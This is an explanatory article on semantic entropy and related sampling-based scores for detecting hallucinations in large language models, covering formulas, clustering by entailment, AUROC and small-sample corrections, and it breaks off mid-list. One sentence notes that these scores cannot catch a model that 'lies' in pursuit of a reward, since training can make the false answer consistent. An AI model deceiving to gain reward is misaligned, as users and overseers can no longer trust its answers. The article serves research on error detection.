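# Semantic entropy and internal divergence as predictors of hallucination in large language models

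## What the scores try to predict

Semantic entropy estimates how uncertain a large language model is about the meaning of its answer to a question. To compute it, a program puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it to predict hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a model that are false or that its source does not support. Related scores compare the sampled answers in other ways, or alter the question slightly and check whether the answer changes. Others measure how far the model's internal states diverge. All these scores rest on the conjecture that a model's answers vary more when it has not learned the correct one.

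### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

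*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, describes more than one way to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can yield different answers. A different draw early in the answer changes the text on which every later probability depends, so two runs that differ at the third word may end up naming different people.

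Temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoding procedure divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and its only rival 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 0.1 the rival comes up about once in 4,800 draws. Temperatures above 1 bring the two probabilities closer together. Samples for a disagreement score therefore have to be drawn at a temperature high enough for alternatives to appear, because near zero even a weak preference looks like certainty.

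Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled answers at temperature 1 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the main paper on the method. They drew each token from the 50 most probable, and within those from the top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and marked that answer right or wrong.

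Current models are still not perfectly consistent on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time, and Rojas reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) that the leading model scores 92.4%.

### Entropy, perplexity and hidden states

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

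H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives one of two answers to a question, and each comes up half the time, the entropy is H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69. If one comes up 90% of the time, H falls to 0.33, and if the model always gives the same answer, H is 0. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, which turns the 0.69 into 1 bit, so two published entropies are comparable only if they use the same base.

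Token entropy is this formula applied to the model's probabilities for the next token. It is high wherever the text could continue in many ways, even if those ways differ only in wording.

Perplexity measures one finished answer and is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.41, roughly as if the model had been choosing evenly among 1.41 tokens at each step. The log-probabilities are averaged because the raw probability of an answer shrinks with every added token, which would make any long answer look doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues use the same averaging, which they call length normalization, but concede that it has only some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

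Entropy can also be computed over whole answers instead of single tokens. But "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" then count as three outcomes, so a model that almost always names Paris still gets a high score. Semantic entropy avoids this by computing entropy over the meanings of the answers.

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model holds for a token at a given layer. Each layer updates the vector, and the model converts the final layer's vector into next-token probabilities. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read these vectors without waiting for the model to generate text.

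### The errors that go by the name hallucination

The word hallucination has come to cover "almost every kind of being wrong", according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post in which the Oxford group OATML explains its paper. The group objects that different mechanisms cause these errors, and no one method should be expected to find them all.

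Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" and, under identical instructions, sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on the G12C mutant of the protein KRAS, so G12D, a different mutation at the same position, is wrong. The G12C answers are correct but just as arbitrary, and a user who asks once cannot tell whether the answer they got is the correct one. A disagreement score is computed from multiple sampled answers to the question, so it is equally high whichever answer the user sees.

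Disagreement scores can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, gives the example of the false claim that vaccines cause autism. The claim appears often enough in training data that a model may learn it as a pattern. A model that has learned it can repeat it in every sample, and its disagreement score will then be close to zero.

Systematic failures of reasoning can be just as stable. A model may apply the same faulty method each time, or rely on a pattern from its training in a setting where it no longer holds. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which the sampled answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, agree but are wrong. If a model instead makes a mistake at a different step each time, its answers vary, and a disagreement score can detect that.

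Farquhar and colleagues also exclude deception, in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. If training has favoured a particular false answer, we have no reason to expect the answer to change between samples.

In an older sense, hallucination means departing from a supplied text, as when a summary adds something that the article does not contain. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a user whose text placed the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a model whose response contradicted it. The response is an error because it conflicts with the text. Asking again would reveal the error only if it was arbitrary, not if it recurred in every sample.

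### Agreement as a sign of knowledge

*SelfCheck-Eval* (2025), a paper on a hallucination detector, states that a model with accurate knowledge should give answers with low variance, and that high variance suggests a gap in its knowledge. A model that names Germany every time it is asked for Albert Einstein's birthplace is probably recalling a fact, while one that names Germany, then Austria, then Switzerland probably lacks that fact. Grounded recall is answering from a fact that the model learned in training or received in the prompt, and extrapolation is answering when neither source settles the question. The conjecture under test is that disagreement between samples rises as a model moves from grounded recall to extrapolation.

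*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a clear example of extrapolation. A leading open-source model was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to give a date only if it knew the answer. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The paper also argues that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

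The logic behind the conjecture holds in only one direction. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) points out that a model that answers a prompt accurately every time must answer consistently, so inconsistent answers cannot all be accurate. Consistent answers, however, may all be inaccurate. Disagreement is therefore strong evidence of error, much stronger than agreement is of accuracy. The strength of the evidence from agreement depends on how often models repeat their mistakes, which has to be measured.

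Guesses can also agree by chance. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses each answer with equal probability will give five identical answers one time in 16, and ten identical answers one time in 512. Agreement is more likely when the guesses favour one answer. If a model defaults to 1 January whenever it has not learned a person's birthday, that date will recur across samples just as a learned date would.

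High entropy is a sign of missing knowledge only when the question has a single right answer. "Who won the World Cup?" has many, depending on the sport and the year, so a well-informed model could reasonably name several countries. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the question itself aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more information could remove, epistemic. Hallucination detection aims to measure epistemic uncertainty, but entropy rises with both kinds, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate them.

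### Closed-book questions

Most tests of these scores use closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no source passage and has to answer from what it retained in training. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary-school math word problems. Some of these collections come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because models given the passages answered too many questions correctly, leaving too few confabulations to study.

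The models in that experiment, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now several generations old, but guessing on closed-book questions remains common. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, so a model that lacks the answer scores best by declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics; the current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

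Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that got 70% of the 3,000 questions right and had a rate of 59% would have given about 530 wrong answers, or 18% of the total. Rates vary widely between models, and the lowest on the same page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate also does not separate confabulations from consistent errors, because the firm puts each question to the model only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and one answer cannot show whether a second would have matched it.

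Researchers mark an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer from the collection. The strictest rule requires an exact match. A looser one measures how many words the two answers share. Farquhar and colleagues used this rule for short phrases, with a cut-off of 0.5 on the standard overlap measure, F1. Full sentences always have little overlap with a two-word reference, so for these they gave GPT-4 the question and both answers and asked whether the two meant the same. The choice of rule changes results. For example, when the question was when BSkyB's digital service was launched, one of the two answers was "1 October 1998" and the other gave only the year. An exact-match rule rejects this, but a sensible reader might accept it. Liang and colleagues complain that researchers often leave the rule implicit and then compare results across papers as though they had all used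 the same one.

### AUROC and rejection accuracy

Once every answer has a mark and an uncertainty score, the usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Here are five invented answers in order of uncertainty:

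| Answer | Uncertainty score | Mark | Accuracy on the rows below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | wrong | 75% |
| B | 0.9 | right | 67% |
| C | 0.5 | wrong | 100% |
| D | 0.3 | right | 100% |
| E | 0.0 | right | – |

The two wrong answers, A and C, and the three right ones, B, D and E, make six pairs. A pair is in the correct order when the wrong answer has the higher score. A scores higher than B, D and E, and C scores higher than D and E but not B, so five of the six pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the AUROC. The AUROC by itself also does not give a cut-off above which to distrust an answer.

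Suppose that C is a consistent error, which the model repeats in every sample. C's score drops to 0.0, which is lower than the scores of B and D and tied with that of E. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 3.5/6, or 0.58, although the model has made the same mistakes as before. Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because their marks also count errors like C, which the method was never meant to find. That is a fair claim about the method, but someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer needs the figure for all errors.

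Rejection accuracy is the accuracy on the questions that remain after a system refuses the most uncertain ones. In the table, the model starts at 60%. Refusing A raises accuracy to 75%, and refusing B as well lowers it to 67%, because B was right. Farquhar and colleagues label the figure by the share of questions kept, so the 75% here is the rejection accuracy at 80%. AURAC is the area under the curve of rejection accuracy across all such cut-offs. Unlike AUROC, it depends heavily on how accurate the model is. A useless score leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so a model that is right 90% of the time would have an AURAC of about 0.9 even with such a score. Comparing two detectors by AURAC makes sense only on the same model and questions.

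## Computing semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) revised the formula. Both versions require sampling answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. Each step leaves some choices open, and two scores are comparable only if those choices match.

### A worked example

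Suppose that a user asks a model who designed a certain bridge. A program samples ten answers, no two of them worded alike. Six name Olsen, three name Peeters and one names Ferri, so the answers form three meaning clusters with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest version of semantic entropy puts these shares straight into the entropy formula:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

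The entropy is in nats because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Without grouping by meaning, the ten answers would count as ten different outcomes with a share of 0.1 each, and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value ten samples can produce. It would also be 2.30 if all ten answers had named Olsen in different words.

Grouping errors can change the score. If the program fails to match "Olsen" with "the engineer K. Olsen" and splits the cluster of six into four and two, the score rises to 1.28, although the model's uncertainty is unchanged. If it wrongly groups the Ferri answer with the three for Peeters, the score falls to 0.67.

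### Grouping answers by entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. For example, "Olsen designed it in 1931" entails "Olsen designed it", but the two are not equivalent because the shorter answer doesn't entail the year. Before checking entailment, their program attaches the question to each answer, so that "Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" is read as "The capital of France is Paris".

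To avoid comparing every answer with every other, the algorithm builds the clusters greedily:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster, checking entailment in both directions.
3. If both checks succeed for some cluster, add the answer to it.
4. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers remain.

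Clustering ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Comparing each answer with one member of a cluster is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The definition of a meaning cluster in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* requires transitivity, but a real classifier can violate it. Suppose it matches "the central nervous system" with both "the brain" and "the brain and spinal cord", but does not match those two with each other. If "the central nervous system" comes first, all three answers form one cluster and the entropy is 0. If "the brain" comes first, there are two clusters and the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can depend on the order of the answers, but found no noticeable problem when they inspected the output.

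### Entailment models and LLM judges

Kuhn and colleagues checked entailment with DeBERTa-large, a small language model fine-tuned to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its decisions matched about 93% of 300 hand-made labels for one question dataset and about 95% of 300 for another. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, with a prompt that contains the question and both answers and asks for one of the same three labels.

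McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested several methods for grouping answers by meaning. They used 131 questions with more than one acceptable answer, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven." A person sorted 100 sampled answers to each question by meaning, and the researchers counted how often each method matched that person's judgment of whether two answers belong together. One method compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text.

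| Clustering method | Agreement when the answers had several meanings | Agreement when all answers meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 84% | 80% |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 85% | 89% |
| Embedding distance (DBSCAN, radius 0.075) | 82% | 79% |

In the last column, every disagreement is a wrong split. The LLM judge separated 20% of the pairs that belonged together, and the entailment model separated 11%. These splits give a positive score to a model that gave the same answer every time. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, and a current model would probably do better.

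Clustering can wrongly separate refusals that mean the same thing. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes an audit of a larger entailment model, in which Claude 4.5 checked the clusters and people reviewed its verdicts. The clustering was 94% accurate, and most of the errors were long-winded refusals that ended up in separate clusters although they all conveyed the same lack of information. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites what appears to be the same audit as evidence that LLM judges cluster reliably, but the clusters in the audit came from an entailment model.

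Grouping refusals correctly creates the opposite problem. Ten answers of "I don't know" form one cluster and score 0, the same as ten confident answers. Farquhar and colleagues encountered refusals with GPT-4 and set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown".

Their experiments also produced clear clustering failures, both splitting answers that should match and merging answers that differ. On the question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in different clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The classifier had applied the rule correctly, but the rule was too strict for the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite failure in their blog post, on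 a question asking what encephalitis is an inflammation of. The program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although they differ in that context, and so missed a real disagreement between the samples.

A looser rule would have merged the date and the year. For short claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues required only that one answer entail the other and that neither contradict the other. This rule is even less transitive than the strict one. "1 October 1998" and "3 October 1998" each match "1998", so if the year comes first, both dates can join its cluster even though they contradict each other.

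How well entailment works also depends on the type of answer. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that an entailment model put all sampled programs into a single cluster for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts. The resulting scores hardly varied and did no better than chance at finding incorrect code. Grouping the programs by whether they function the same way gave a much wider spread of clusters.

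For very short answers, plain text matching can be enough. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that switching from exact matching to a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based score by 1.1 to 2.6 points on two trivia collections. The researchers limit this finding to the entailment model they used, but it suggests that on answers of a few words, an entailment model's mistakes can do more harm than missed paraphrases.

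*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) covers several languages and groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. This avoids the need for an entailment model in each language, but it may group answers that have different meanings, since two answers that differ only in a name or a number may have very similar embeddings. Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend looking at actual clusters from one's own questions before relying on the score, whatever the clustering method.

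### From clusters to an entropy

The bridge example used only counts. When the model's token probabilities are available, the program can weight each cluster by the probabilities of its answers:

P(c) = Σ P(s), summed over the answers s in cluster c

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

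The sum is over distinct wordings, so a wording that is sampled twice should contribute its probability only once. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 and is sampled nine times, while "London" has a probability of 0.1 and is sampled once. Adding the probability for every sample gives weights of 8.1 and 0.1, which makes Paris look 99% certain instead of 90%.

In practice the program has only the wordings it sampled, so it has to estimate the entropy from an incomplete list. The 2023 paper gives this estimator, where |C| is the number of clusters found:

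SE ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ ln P(Cᵢ)

The 2024 paper first rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one, and then weights each term by its cluster:

SE ≈ −Σ P̂(Cᵢ) ln P̂(Cᵢ), where P̂(Cᵢ) = P(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Cⱼ)

With cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the newer formula gives 0.90 and the older one gives 1.34, because the older one counts the single Ferri answer as much as the six for Olsen. Farquhar and colleagues found that the newer formula gives much better results, though they say the two should have the same expected value. That would be true if the older formula averaged over sampled answers, so that a cluster of six counted six times, but as written in 2023 it averages over distinct clusters. They also fixed bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been, so those results are a poor baseline for newer methods.

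Current papers differ on the estimator. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) averages −ln P over the sampled answers and does not rescale the cluster probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) computes the entropy from counts and divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With this normalization, the bridge example scores 0.39 instead of 0.90.

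**Length normalization.** Averaging an answer's log-probabilities amounts to replacing the product of its token probabilities with their geometric mean, which can change which cluster leads. Suppose "Olsen" is one token with probability 0.5, and an answer naming Peeters has five tokens with probability 0.8 each. The product for Peeters is 0.33, so Olsen leads by 0.60 to 0.40 after rescaling. The geometric mean for Peeters is 0.8, so Peeters leads by 0.62 to 0.38 after length normalization and rescaling. The 2024 formula needs the rescaling step because the length-normalized values, 0.5 and 0.8, add up to more than one.

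Kuhn and colleagues interpret this normalization as assuming that a model's uncertainty does not depend on the length of its answer. That is sometimes roughly true, but a longer answer can also indicate more uncertainty. In their tests, normalization had a large effect on a dataset with both long and short reference answers, and no effect on trivia questions, where the reference answers were a few words at most.

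Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) later compared both versions in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, using three models and four question datasets. With two samples per question, the version without length normalization had the higher AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but with five samples, the normalized version had the higher AUROC in eleven. Many of the gaps were small, and the researchers found it difficult to say which version was better.

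**Counting answers.** Discrete semantic entropy, the version in the bridge example, ignores token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the samples. It works with any model that returns text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version. This is because counts and probabilities give nearly identical cluster weights on average, as McCabe and colleagues found on five models and four question collections. Probabilities help when a very rare meaning turns up early, because they show that it is rare.

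### The number of samples and the temperature

Suppose a model gives one meaning with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Five samples will all have the same meaning about 33% of the time, ten about 11% and twenty about 1%. Whenever this happens, the score is 0 and the other meaning is missed. Using few samples also makes the score coarse. Five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, compared with about 40 for ten answers.

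Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples and saw no significant improvement beyond 10, which became the usual number. Farquhar and colleagues also used 10, although they advise in their blog post that "5 or so is plenty". Both recommendations are based on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions. A user who needs a reliable score for one question has reason to take more samples.

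Sampling temperature changes the entropy being estimated. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.61, and at temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.43. A cut-off chosen at one temperature therefore does not carry over to another.

Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, using OPT, a family of models from 2022. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical, and the entailment model's accuracy fell to 61%. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with newer models. The best temperature for a current model may be different, so a few are worth testing on questions with known answers.

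### Correcting for meanings that no sample contains

Semantic entropy computed from a small sample is too low on average, because the formula assigns zero probability to any meaning that did not come up. For the model that splits 0.8 to 0.2 between two meanings, the true entropy is 0.50, but the discrete score averages 0.44 with ten samples and 0.38 with five. The gap widens when there are many possible meanings. The score from ten samples can never exceed 2.30, while a model that spreads its answers evenly over 50 meanings has a true entropy of 3.91.

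McCabe and colleagues measured this bias by treating the score from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, both the discrete score and the version that uses token probabilities were too low, so using probabilities does not remove the bias.

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate the diversity of a habitat from a small catch, and their corrections carry over. The Good-Turing estimate takes the share of samples that are the only member of their cluster as the probability of all the meanings not yet seen. In the bridge example only the Ferri answer stands alone, so the unseen meanings have an estimated probability of 1/10, and the estimated coverage C is 0.9. The Chao-Shen estimator then adjusts the entropy:

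H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ)

Here pᵢ is a cluster's share and n is the number of samples. Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that size appears at least once in n samples. It is smaller for rare clusters, so dividing by it gives them more weight to account for other meanings that the sampling missed. In the example, the shares become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, the denominators are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.61, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

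The Chao-Shen correction fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. It also fails when all ten agree, because no meaning appears only once and the score stays at 0. McCabe and colleagues handle the first case with a hybrid estimator that uses a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on graded entailment scores between the answers. The hybrid had the lowest error of the three discrete estimators in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 2.04 without correction, 1.31 with Chao-Shen and 0.73 with the hybrid. On three questions, however, a rare second meaning turned up within the first ten samples, and the corrected score was about ten times too high.

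McCabe and Huang (2026) propose another correction for small samples in *SENECA*. It estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings by finding a value at which a sample of this size would be expected to miss about that much probability. In simulations with ten samples drawn from more than ten equally likely categories, the typical error fell from 1.39 to 0.49. No estimator can be unbiased in general, and this one also returns 0 when all the samples have the same meaning.

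Better estimates of entropy have brought only small gains in finding wrong answers. McCabe and Huang tested five models on six question collections. Five corrected estimators, including theirs, beat plain semantic entropy, but their overall AUROCs lay within 0.0006 of one another. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that raises most scores by a similar amount barely changes it. Correction matters more when comparing scores computed from different numbers of samples or applying a fixed cut-off.

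### Sampling until the estimate settles

A fixed number of samples wastes effort on questions where the first few already settle the matter. Ciosek and colleagues, who work at Spotify, let the number vary. Their method starts from a prior belief about how probability might be spread over the possible meanings, and updates it after each sample. If there are K possible meanings, cⱼ samples have meaning j, N is the total number of samples, and α sets the strength of the prior, then the expected entropy is

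E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ [(cⱼ + α) / (N + Kα)] ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm. Unlike the corrections from ecology, this estimate stays above zero when all samples agree. With two possible meanings and α = 1, five identical answers give 0.35 and ten give 0.25, so more agreement counts as stronger evidence of certainty.

The full method also uses a training set to estimate how many meanings the answers to a question tend to have. It then takes into account that a meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the sampled wordings that express it. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy must be low, so even a single sample is informative.

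The program keeps sampling until the variance of its estimate falls below a chosen limit. (The inequality in this stopping rule appears to be reversed in the paper's text and pseudocode.) Questions with scattered answers therefore get more samples than questions with consistent answers. Ciosek and colleagues report that, on average across datasets, their method needs 59% as many samples as the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC.

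Building the training set also requires sampling answers. For each combination of model and question collection, the researchers set aside 200 questions with 100 sampled answers each, or 20,000 answers in all. Saving four samples per question offsets a training set of that size after about 5,000 questions. A smaller one may be enough, but the saving is most useful to someone who asks many questions of the same kind.

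### Computing cost

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, including both the extra samples and the comparisons between them. They call this comparable to having a model reason step by step before it answers. If a model already reasons at length, the tenfold increase applies to that longer computation, because each sample repeats the reasoning.

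How much time the comparisons add depends on the classifier. Kuhn and colleagues point out that DeBERTa-large, with 1.5 billion parameters, compares two answers faster than a large model generates a single token. An LLM judge needs one call for each direction of each comparison, so clustering ten answers takes between 18 and 90 calls. Even a small entailment model can be slow on modest hardware. McCabe and Huang's clustering took about three days on an ordinary processor, or roughly nine seconds per question per model.

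*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors and found that collecting the evidence, such as extra samples, often takes more computing resources than any other step in detection. The samples can be generated in parallel, so ten answers need not take ten times as long as one.

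## Other measures of disagreement between samples

Semantic entropy groups answers into clusters and treats all differences between clusters alike. If half of a model's answers are "1 October 1998" and the other half are only "1998", the score is 0.69, the same as for an even split between "1 October 1998" and "12 March 2004". The score also applies to the question as a whole rather than to individual answers. Several later measures use the same kind of samples but compare or combine them differently.

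### Scoring one answer against the others

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, scores a single answer from a model. It draws more samples from the same prompt and checks each sentence of the answer against every sample. It needs only the model's text output, so it works with any model.

The NLI version is named after natural language inference, the task of judging entailment. An entailment model takes a sample as the premise and a sentence r of the main answer as the hypothesis. The program ignores the neutral label and turns the raw scores for entailment and contradiction into a probability of contradiction. It then averages over the N samples:

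S(r) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradiction between r and sample n)

The BERTScore version measures similarity instead. BERTScore compares two sentences by matching the embeddings of their tokens. For each sample, the program finds the sentence most similar to r, and it subtracts the average of these best matches from 1:

S(r) = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ B(r, sₙₖ)

Here sₙₖ is sentence k of sample n. This version can miss a contradiction that the NLI version would detect, because contradictory sentences such as "Olsen designed it" and "Peeters designed it" can share most of their words. A third version uses a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5.

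In the bridge example, six of the ten samples named Olsen, three named Peeters and one named Ferri. If the entailment model treats every other name as a certain contradiction, SelfCheckGPT gives a score of 0.4 when the main answer is Olsen and 0.9 when it is Ferri. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases. However, the SelfCheckGPT score does not depend on how the other answers are distributed. Olsen scores 0.4 whether the other four samples all name Peeters or each name a different person, while semantic entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the Olsen answer.

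*SelfCheck-Eval* compares these versions on biographies and competition mathematics. It scores them by the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying accurate text. A random ranking scores about the share of text that is accurate. On 1,908 sentences from biographies, the NLI version scored 66, against 27 for a random ranking. On 998 GPT-4o solutions to problems from a US mathematics competition, the NLI version scored only 17 and the BERTScore version 18, against 14 for a random ranking. The version that asks a language model, here GPT-3.5, scored 57. One likely reason for the weak NLI and BERTScore results is that two solutions can share most of their steps but end in different answers, or take different routes to the same answer. Comparing final answers makes more sense for mathematics than comparing the full text.

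### Graded similarity and the von Neumann entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace clusters with a matrix of similarities between answers. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal entries sum to one, which is what "unit trace" means. If the matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, its eigenvalues λᵢ behave like probabilities, and the score is their entropy:

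KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Physicists call this the von Neumann entropy and use it for mixtures of quantum states. For two answers with similarity s, the matrix has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of s/2, so its eigenvalues are (1+s)/2 and (1−s)/2.

| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The values are the same for ten answers that split evenly between a full date and a year. If the two forms have a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.33, whereas semantic entropy is 0.69.

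Semantic entropy is the special case in which similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The bridge example then has eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.90. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering, there is a matrix whose entropy equals the semantic entropy.

A table of raw entailment judgments doesn't always give a valid matrix. In the earlier example where "the central nervous system" matches two answers that do not match each other, the similarity matrix has a negative eigenvalue, −0.41 before scaling, whose logarithm is undefined. To avoid this, the researchers treat the answers as points in a network. In each direction, entailment adds 1 to the weight of the link between two answers, a neutral verdict adds 0.5 and a contradiction adds nothing. They then compute a heat kernel,

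K = exp(−tL)

where L is the network's Laplacian matrix, which holds each answer's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative link weights elsewhere. The kernel describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others in time t, and it never has negative eigenvalues. Every pair of answers enters the matrix, so the order of the samples does not matter.

With the heat kernel, the score is above 0 even when all the answers agree. At t = 0.3, the published formulas give 0.15 for ten equivalent answers, 1.30 for ten that are all neutral to one another and 2.30 for ten that all contradict one another. Semantic entropy gives 2.30 in both of the last two cases. Separating these cases is useful if the entailment model can reliably tell a neutral pair from a contradiction. The values also change with t, so a cut-off chosen for semantic entropy does not apply to them.

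The heat-kernel version needs only text. Nikitin and colleagues tested it on 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five question sets, and it outperformed semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.84 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy, and 0.87 on the biomedical set BioASQ, compared with 0.74. For Falcon 40B Instruct on real Google searches, its AUROC was lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.78. A second version, which the researchers recommend for models without instruction tuning, also uses the token probabilities of the clusters.

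### Answers that contain one another

A similarity of 0.8 does not show why two answers are close. "In the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" are close because the first entails the second, but semantic entropy still separates them. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, released in 2026 under a 2027 conference date, use the one-way entailments that clustering discards. Their score, Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU), takes five steps:

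1. Cluster the answers as for semantic entropy.
2. Draw an arrow from each cluster to every more general cluster that it entails.
3. Find the roots, which are the clusters that no other cluster entails. These are the most specific answers.
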